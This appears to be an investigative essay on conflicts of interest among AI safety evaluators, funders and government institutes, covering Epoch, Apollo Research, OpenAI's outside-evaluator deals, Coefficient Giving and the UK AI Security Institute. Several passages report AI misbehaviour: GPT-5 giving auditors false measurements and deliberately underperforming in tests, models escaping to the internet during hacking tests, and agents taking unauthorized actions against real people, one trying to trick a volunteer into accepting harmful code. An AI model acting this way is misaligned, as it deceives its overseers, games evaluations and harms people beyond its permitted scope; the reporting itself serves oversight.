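Epoch also lists its clients, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid Epoch again in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned evaluations of their models. Epoch doesn't publish what any of them paid, so outsiders can't tell how much income it would lose if one of these relationships ended.

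When it chooses clients, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. This condition is useful but incomplete. The FrontierMath contract arguably met it, since Epoch could publish any score it liked, but Epoch still couldn't say who had paid for the test. Its separate commitment to disclose sponsorship and access to data covers this gap. Epoch also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize rich companies, and spends the profit mainly on its public research. If the profit comes to fund more of that research, Epoch will depend more on clients returning to sustain it.

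Epoch also depends slightly on equity, because it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these shares will rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. A 1% move in their price changes the value of each $1 million held by $10,000, which is little for an organization of this size. But Epoch publishes research on chips and data centres, and its clients include investment firms, so it would be sensible for it to disclose the size of the holding.

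### Departures to Mechanize and Apollo

By June 2025, Besiroglu and three other employees had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data to help AI automate work. Someone who funds Epoch because they fear rapid AI progress could reasonably feel that their money had trained people to speed it up. Sevilla responds that Epoch is neutral on whether AI progress is good and employs people with very different views, and he considers it natural for some of them to leave and act on those views. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had instead set up Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

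These departures don't show that Epoch drifted from its stated aim, which is to inform the public about AI. It never committed to slowing AI down. People left for both sides of the argument, so there is no clear selection effect either. Coefficient evidently didn't consider Mechanize a reason to stop giving, since its grants in 2026 totaled $26.1 million, more than in the previous four years combined.

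The departures do point to a conflict of interest that a list of funders wouldn't show. AI developers are the obvious customers for the kind of data Mechanize makes. Staff at an evaluator may expect to sell to developers or work for them one day, and a reputation for being difficult could hurt their chances. Nothing suggests that Besiroglu had such plans when Epoch negotiated with OpenAI, but he did help lead the organization that accepted the contract.

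### Apollo Research's fees and investors

Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Coefficient gave it start-up funding. Unlike METR, Apollo thinks evaluators should charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like the larger, established ones. It has several rules to limit the resulting conflicts:

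- Its pay can't depend on the outcome of the work.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

The Gujarat experiment gives some support to paying assessors enough to cover their work. But clients also pay in the established industries of auditing and credit rating, and neither is a reassuring model. Apollo's first rule prevents a developer from paying more for a clean result, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time.

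In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, arguing that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, none of them an AI developer, and bought its intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might make this change.

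To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The board has three seats for now, so it has one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He is an unusually credible choice, but the other two directors can outvote him, and mission directors will still hold a third of the seats when the board has six members.

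Apollo now sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents while they work. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, start-ups and multinational companies use it. Watcher gives Apollo income that doesn't come from evaluations, but also a commercial incentive to stress that agents are dangerous. That incentive may not offset the temptation to please developers, because an evaluator can warn about AI in general and still judge a particular client's model leniently.

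Apollo's published findings are some evidence that it doesn't do this. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises and deliberately underperformed in tests, although it deceived less often than o3. OpenAI kept working with Apollo afterwards. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the two presented joint evaluations and an early method for reducing scheming. The collaboration gave Apollo a stake in whether that method works. Apollo's home page also carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, which would be awkward to display if Apollo published a damning report on OpenAI.

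### Paid and unpaid evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, two of which it pays. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives the financial terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes many of the limits.

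| Evaluator | Paid by OpenAI? | Task | Limits or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Yes | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | Yes | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | No, but it may take computing credits | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and check its monitoring | Some freedom to choose what to investigate, but a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
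| Transluce | No, but it may take computing credits | Check whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

The terms don't divide neatly between paid and unpaid evaluators, although comparing four organizations with different tasks gives only weak evidence. Transluce takes no fee, yet it needs approval for what it sees and whom it talks to, much as Apollo does. METR also got less than it had asked for. This suggests that the evaluators accepted restrictions because OpenAI controls access, and that refusing a fee gave them little extra bargaining power. Payment may matter more for Goodfire, whose job is partly to help its client build better models.

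Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. It can also report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will see the full reports and can question the evaluators directly.

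Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, argues that the assessments can't be independent when OpenAI has the final say over so much of what the evaluators examine. Mowshowitz calls the four organizations credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged.

The restrictions also fall short of Apollo's own standard. On 29 September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators with "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it accepted much less from a client that pays it. Apollo has published the restrictions and hasn't claimed that they meet its standard, so it seems to have compromised rather than changed its mind. An offer from OpenAI to renew the arrangement on the same terms would be a better test, because Apollo would have to decide whether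 a pilot's limits are acceptable permanently.

Evaluators and their clients can also share responsibility for an accident. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests at two outside testing partners. It blamed the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. The partners identified the incidents themselves, which counts in their favour. But an evaluator whose test went wrong has a reputation to protect, and may be as keen as the developer to describe the failure as a lesson for the whole industry.

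## Safety donors with ties to AI companies

Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest single source of money for AI safety work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to the field since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. The estimate is rough, because the article also gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for every cause since 2011, while Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts that total at $7 billion. Most of Coefficient's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Coefficient had ties to AI developers before Anthropic existed.

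### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. That would be over a fifth of what OpenAI says it raised as a nonprofit. In its account of the decision, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were both its technical advisers. They also shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

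The advisers' role probably matters more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again about the grant. At least two of them worked for OpenAI, whose staff also reviewed the public account of the grant before it appeared. The grant may still have been a good one. Few people understood the subject in 2017, many of them knew each other, and Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI laboratories and safety organizations. But readers can't tell how much of the favourable assessment came from people whose employer would receive the money.

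The disclosure identifies a conflict of interest but contains no prediction that it would bend anyone's judgment, so it is only part of a structural warning. Open Philanthropy came closer to a complete warning when it discussed concentration of funding. It said it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organization's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but less comfortable with its share of other safety groups' budgets.

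In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures with its grants by default and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. This made later conflicts harder for outsiders to see. The people it had named in March later held important positions at Anthropic and on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and used to be a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). His spokesman declined to tell the Times which nonprofit holds the shares, so a group that Moskovitz funds can't tell how much its next grant depends on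 Anthropic's share price.

Funding for the causes Moskovitz supports could depend heavily on Anthropic's share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value had slipped towards $1 trillion by late November. Forbes puts the transferred shares at up to 0.8% of the company, which would make them worth up to $8 billion at that value, more than Coefficient has given away in its history. A 10% fall in the price would cost the nonprofit up to $800 million, or 40% of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give this year. The transfer removed Moskovitz's personal stake, but the causes he supports still have a financial stake in Anthropic, as they do when the company's employees pledge their shares.

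Moskovitz has nonetheless criticized the company. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares, so his statement is some evidence that the investment doesn't determine his opinion. The evidence would be stronger if he had made a sacrifice to back up his statement. He had earlier fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, but he had given OpenAI a donation, so the quarrel put none of his investments at risk.

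### Coefficient and its future donors

Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He has publicly disclosed his wife's significant equity in Anthropic and her equity in OpenAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient's grants, but argues that no mechanism would prevent that influence. Coefficient may have internal rules for such cases, but outsiders would need to see them to judge whether they work.

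Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, pointed out a conflict that may become more important. The policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but Transformer quotes him as saying that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could own no shares and take no fees from Anthropic, yet still hope for gifts from people whose wealth depends on its verdict. Karnofsky gave this warning from inside the company, months before its listing.

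Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he doesn't think it has the personal stakes that the companies' leaders have in their rivalry. Coefficient's past spending supports him, since most of the money came from Facebook. That may change, because Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Coefficient invites people who want to give over $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes. Wealthy Anthropic employees can instead choose one of several rival advisers or none, so Coefficient has a reason to keep them happy even before they give.

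Coefficient's existing donor limits what it can recommend. In a forum comment, Berger announced that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, was now open to funding work on whether AI systems have moral status, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Good Ventures had evidently been less willing to fund these areas before. Donors are entitled to such preferences, and these have no obvious connection to Anthropic. But when one donor supplies so much of a field's money, its lack of interest in a subject can leave researchers with few other sources of funding, even if Coefficient's staff think the work is worthwhile.

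### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, has distributed about $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Tallinn lets other people choose the grants because he has investments in AI companies.

This arrangement makes it harder for him to reward a friendly group or punish a critical one. It does less to limit his influence over selection, since he still appoints the people who choose. Those people know where the money comes from, and if they belong to the same small community as him, they may share its assumptions about which companies are trustworthy without ever consulting him.

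Some of Tallinn's grants have gone to groups that warn about the industry. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists just over $2 million in 2025 for Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Tallinn is also the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of 12 AI companies. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, and later to the equivalent of 1.7.

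The falling score counts against the idea that Tallinn's money buys praise. Anthropic's first place is harder to interpret, because the company may have better practices than its rivals. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also notes that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Because SaferAI publishes its method, an outside group could apply it to the same companies and see whether Anthropic still comes first.

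### The new fortunes

Anthropic's founders announced their 80% pledge in January 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem", by which he meant extreme inequality. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the listing, so the pledges come to at least

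$$7 \times \$20\text{ billion} \times 0.8 = \$112\text{ billion}$$

or 16 times what Coefficient has given away so far. The founders are not legally bound to give any of it. Critics of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, say that most signatories have not yet followed through.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the company's matching scheme for pledged shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The scheme and the company's own gift would together direct roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, according to Sultan and Shah (2026), *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, those shares would be worth about $300 billion. Only part of this will go to AI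 safety, since many of these donors also care about global health and animal welfare.

The company's gift is a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises it 5% of the shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and says the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Suppose that these increases compound and the board makes every addition. After $n$ of them, a company that started at value $V_0$ has given the fund shares worth

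$$(0.05 + 0.02n) \times 1.5^n \, V_0$$

After four increases, the company would be worth about five times its starting value, and the fund's stake about 13 times its starting value. Anthropic presents this as a way to devote more of the company to the public good as it grows. It also means anyone who expects money from the fund gains more than proportionally from Anthropic's growth and would lose more than proportionally from a long pause.

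The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a separate charity, and Anthropic has yet to explain how it will govern the fund. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might support is help for workers displaced by AI, not safety research. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai sees such gifts as reputation management by companies that expect public resentment. That may be part of the motive, but a gift made for that reason could still do a great deal of good.

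Smith expects the OpenAI Foundation to be the other main channel for the new fortunes. Berger told him that one of its large programmes, on society's resilience to AI, overlaps with areas that Coefficient has funded. The Foundation has also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease. It has a closer tie to an AI developer than Moskovitz or Tallinn does, because it controls OpenAI. Longterm Wiki lists Bret Taylor as chair of both the Foundation's board and the company's. A safety group that takes the Foundation's money and criticizes OpenAI is criticizing the source of nearly all its funder's wealth.

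| Donor | Scale | Tie to a developer | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, advised by Coefficient | About $2 billion from Coefficient in 2026, for all causes | Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and gave the shares to a nonprofit | Coefficient recommends them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $150 million since 2019 | Tallinn invested early in Anthropic | People other than Tallinn |
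| Anthropic's founders | At least $112 billion pledged | Run Anthropic and own shares | The founders or their advisers |
| Anthropic's employees | About half take part in the matching scheme | Work for Anthropic and own shares | Each employee |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, possibly more later | Anthropic owns it | Not yet announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $140 billion in shares at the end of 2025 | Controls OpenAI | The Foundation |

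### How donors influence a field without instructions

A donor can change a field's balance of opinion without reducing anyone's budget. For example, a field might have 20 safety groups that each spend $1 million a year. Ten argue for legal limits on AI development, and ten help companies test their models. If new donors add $40 million and give 80% of it to the testing groups, those groups' combined budget rises to $42 million, while the budget of the groups that want limits rises to $18 million. The share of money behind legal limits falls from 50% to 30%.

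This can happen even if the donors aren't trying to protect their shares. People who think AI development should stop are less likely to join an AI company, so those who became rich at one will tend to prefer work that assumes development will continue. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026 called the result a form of regulatory capture through philanthropy. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good, led many people to work on AI safety, some of them at Anthropic. Those employees may now fund the groups that assess their employer.

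The essay anticipated the objection that a community is merely funding what it believes in. It answered that funding becomes capture once it weakens a group's capacity to publish findings that threaten the donor, whether or not the group ever has such findings. This is a sensible reason to design institutions carefully, but it is hard to test as a description of what has happened. However many criticisms a group publishes, someone can still say that it has become less able to publish a worse one.

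It is also unclear how much the new donors will agree with each other. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. That is a strong link for one company, but those employees are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff. The essay's argument requires only that the donors have broadly similar outlooks, which could come from sharing a workplace and advisers.

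Groups can also respond to gifts they only expect to receive. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who leads a division of the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, discussed how donors should plan for a large influx of Anthropic money. A Coefficient employee advised organizations to prepare for media attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct". By November, KQED was reporting that nonprofits were preparing to expand. A director who hopes for such a gift might postpone a report that criticizes Anthropic or never commission it. This would be almost impossible to document, because an unwritten report leaves no record and there are many innocent reasons for not writing one.

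Both effects are stronger when an organization gets most of its money from one donor. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face alongside METR, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million, over 12 times its 2024 spending. Part of the swing may come from accounting, since a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, one grantmaker's decision greatly affected the finances of an organization that OpenAI later chose as an outside investigator. Nothing suggests that Coefficient asked for anything improper in return, but Redwood would find it very hard to replace that grant.

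Coefficient also helps decide which organizations exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a May 2026 hiring notice in which Coefficient planned to identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and create new grantees. One new employee would direct over $30 million in their first year. According to the article, there are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior, so a mistaken belief they share could affect much of the field. Coefficient itself has publicly called for more funders.

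### Grants to critics, and refusals

The best recent evidence against a strong version of this theory is the MisAnthropic Statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before the company's shares began trading. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while advertising it to investors, abandoning its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and people who want AI development to go faster.

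Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly half of the centre's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* also lists $1 million from Tallinn in 2024. Two donors with Anthropic investments thus helped build the centre, and their support didn't stop it from attacking Anthropic at a very inconvenient time. But these grants came at least two years before the statement, so they are weak evidence of whether either donor would fund such a campaign today. How the donors respond to the centre's next applications will be a better test.

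Other safety researchers also broke with Anthropic just as its staff were becoming rich enough to fund them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The prospect of gifts had not silenced the whole field in November 2026. But people who don't want or expect Anthropic money are the most likely to speak, and journalists can't easily interview those who chose to stay quiet.

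METR, which lists grants from Tallinn's fund, reported that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of help from AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) treats this as support for Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned over safety in September. An investor could read the same finding as good news about productivity, so it is weak evidence that METR will publish things that hurt Anthropic.

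Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, which makes it a natural test case for donor bias. But a funder with no Anthropic shares might also refuse because it disagreed with a pause or thought protests were ineffective. Elmore's accusation would be more convincing if Coefficient had rejected several strong groups that wanted a halt while funding weaker ones that didn't.

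Coefficient also turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a group that built tools for safety researchers and had no dispute with Anthropic. Its founder wrote afterwards that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He also said that AI companies had released features similar to his tools, which gives Coefficient an ordinary reason to decline. His complaint is better evidence that safety funding is concentrated than that Coefficient shows favouritism.

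Grants made before Anthropic existed offer a partial comparison. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a three-year, $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the institute (MIRI). Transformer now names MIRI among the groups unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock. MIRI has since moved from mainly technical research towards public campaigning for a halt, so a change in the donor's interests may not explain the difference. Even in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI.

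### Predictions to check by 2031

The forum essay made three predictions for the following five years and described them as directional, not as clean tests:

- Money from Anthropic equity will grow to a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, perhaps over 40%.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

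The author would admit to having been wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

After eight months, the forecast about Anthropic equity has not yet come true in any visible way. The founders can't yet sell most of their shares, and Moskovitz's past grants came mainly from his Facebook fortune. But very little would have to happen for it to come true. If other donors give $F$ a year, Anthropic money $A$ exceeds 40% of the total when

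$$\frac{A}{A+F} > 0.4, \quad \text{so} \quad A > \tfrac{2}{3}F$$

Suppose other donors give $500 million. Anthropic money would have to exceed $333 million to make up more than 40% of the total. If the founders spent a tenth of their $112 billion each year, about 3% of that spending would be enough. Money from the OpenAI Foundation wouldn't count towards the 40%, although it creates the same kind of conflict.

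Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to judge the forecast about groups that want binding limits. The grants to the AI Futures Project and the refusal of PauseAI are single cases, and the essay has no baseline for measuring growth. Researchers could build a useful record by listing each group's 2025 income, classifying its published recommendations before looking at its later funding, and updating the list every year.

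METR has raised money successfully so far. Its $71 million of commitments in six months exceeds the $36 million grant to Redwood and the $22.7 million grant to Epoch, though these figures cover different periods. But METR raised most of its money from donors outside the industry, which is the exception the essay allowed for. Because of that exception, and because the essay doesn't say which evaluators count as aligned with Anthropic, almost any outcome could fit its forecast.

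### The shortage of other money

AI safety groups could avoid most of the conflict of interest by refusing every donor with a tie to a developer, but much of the field could close without that money. Berger told Smith that Redwood's work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety groups lost about $32 million a year in grants and became more dependent on Coefficient.

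This argument is strongest for small technical projects that don't judge any company, and weaker for evaluators and groups that advise governments on regulation, because people rely on their judgments and can't easily check them. METR, a prominent evaluator, has raised large sums while refusing gifts from AI lab employees. Smaller groups may not be able to do the same, because METR's fame helps it attract foundations that had never funded AI safety before.

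Other funders include the MacArthur, Hewlett, Sloan and Templeton foundations, which have started to support work on AI safety or governance. Some public funding is still linked to donors with ties to AI companies. The US National Science Foundation, for example, runs a $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy. Berger also thinks that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he sees philanthropy as a way to train people whom regulators could hire later. If he is right, some future regulators will have trained on grants from donors who own shares in the companies they regulate.

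## Government institutes that test models by agreement

A government can pay for AI testing out of taxes, so its institute doesn't need fees from developers or gifts from people who own AI shares. The best-funded example is the UK AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has £360 million of government money, about $480 million, and roughly 100 employees. But it has no regulatory power, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. If developers still seem to influence its judgments, its need for access is a likelier cause than money.

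### The promises of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, he welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" and said he planned for the new institute to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

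Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving the institute early access, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. Nick Clegg of Meta complained about companies having to satisfy every country separately. The report may have been wrong, since one forum commenter wrote that people at the institute and at one of the companies had privately denied that DeepMind was the only laboratory sharing models early.

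It is unclear whether any company broke its promise, because the exact terms apparently never became public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a 2024 critique by a British research group, describes a commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to provide models before release. Sunak's phrase "privileged access" could also cover extra permissions on a model already on sale. The companies gained goodwill at the summit from this vague promise, but the government institute could not enforce it.

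Access later became more regular. The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. By October 2025 the total was over 30, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minister still described the testing as voluntary, and access has been uneven in the known cases.

| Model | Did the institute test it before release? |
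|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | No, according to Politico |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No, according to Time |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes |

The Gemini case involved the only company that Politico had credited with keeping its promise, so a good record one year didn't guarantee access the next.

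When developers do cooperate, they can share a lot. In 2025 OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and models without guardrails, as CyberScoop reported. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents this work, and similar work with Anthropic, as a way to inform governments and help the companies strengthen their systems. Helping a company improve its safeguards could give the institute a stake in the safeguards' success, much as Apollo has a stake in the method it developed with OpenAI. The institute's researchers still don't learn how developers train their models.

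### The new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed the institute's name from Safety to Security. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He insisted that the work wouldn't change, but his department said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that Sunak had promised research on everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in the article.

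The government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Developers may well have preferred an institute that didn't publish on bias, because bias affects products they already sell. The government cited no new evidence that bias mattered less, so the change meets two of the tests for drift.

Politics is nevertheless a better explanation than pressure from developers. Donald Trump had returned to office less than four weeks earlier, and the American institute's name also lost the word "safety" that year. The narrower remit still covered the dangers that would embarrass a developer most. The institute also continued some work on wider social questions, publishing a study later in 2025 that showed chatbots can sway people's political opinions. Still, taxpayer funding gives ministers a say over which questions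 the institute studies, and they also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

### What the institute publishes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute to provide "publicly accountable evaluations" (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*), but the institute publishes selectively. The trade body techUK (2024) explained that the institute would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, release selected results, and restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information. When the institute published its first results in May 2024, it didn't name the models or their developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

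The institute has become more open since then. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public analysis of trends in the testing it has done since November 2023. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But The New York Times reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

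Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse it, and a private warning gives the developer time to fix the problem. But secrecy could also hide how weak the safeguards were before the fix, how often a company rejected the institute's advice, or a test that a developer cut short. "Proprietary" is also a broad category, and if developers decide what it covers, they can keep some of the evidence against them from the public.

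Outsiders don't know which tests took place. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models before release. The government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If no report appears on a new model, the institute may have found nothing wrong, found something too sensitive to print, or never received the model.

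Parliament could in principle ask for more in private, but it has had trouble even getting a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that the institute had not confirmed a July request until September. The institute then offered a date that fell in a recess.

### The institute's report on Mythos 5

In August 2026 the institute published its most awkward finding so far, about models from two companies whose cooperation it needs. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July hacking exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

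Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The overall rate was therefore 10 in 122, or 8%, but the rates for the two models were very different:

$$\text{Mythos 5: } \frac{9}{43} \approx 21\%, \qquad \text{GPT-5.6 Sol: } \frac{1}{35} \approx 3\%$$

These aren't reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and misconfigured the task in several runs. But the report names both models and gives the numbers needed to calculate the difference, which would be surprising if the institute were protecting Anthropic.

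The institute also admitted that it had deliberately allowed internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and hadn't reconsidered these risks quickly enough as models improved. These admissions make the report more credible, but they also suited the developers, because they put part of the blame on the test. The institute plans to have METR review the incident, but it has given METR money, so that review will also have a conflict of interest.

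The episode was also less damaging to the developers than it would have been a month earlier, because both companies had just disclosed similar incidents themselves. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. The institute would have struggled to keep the episode quiet, since it had to notify the platform and the people its agents had targeted.

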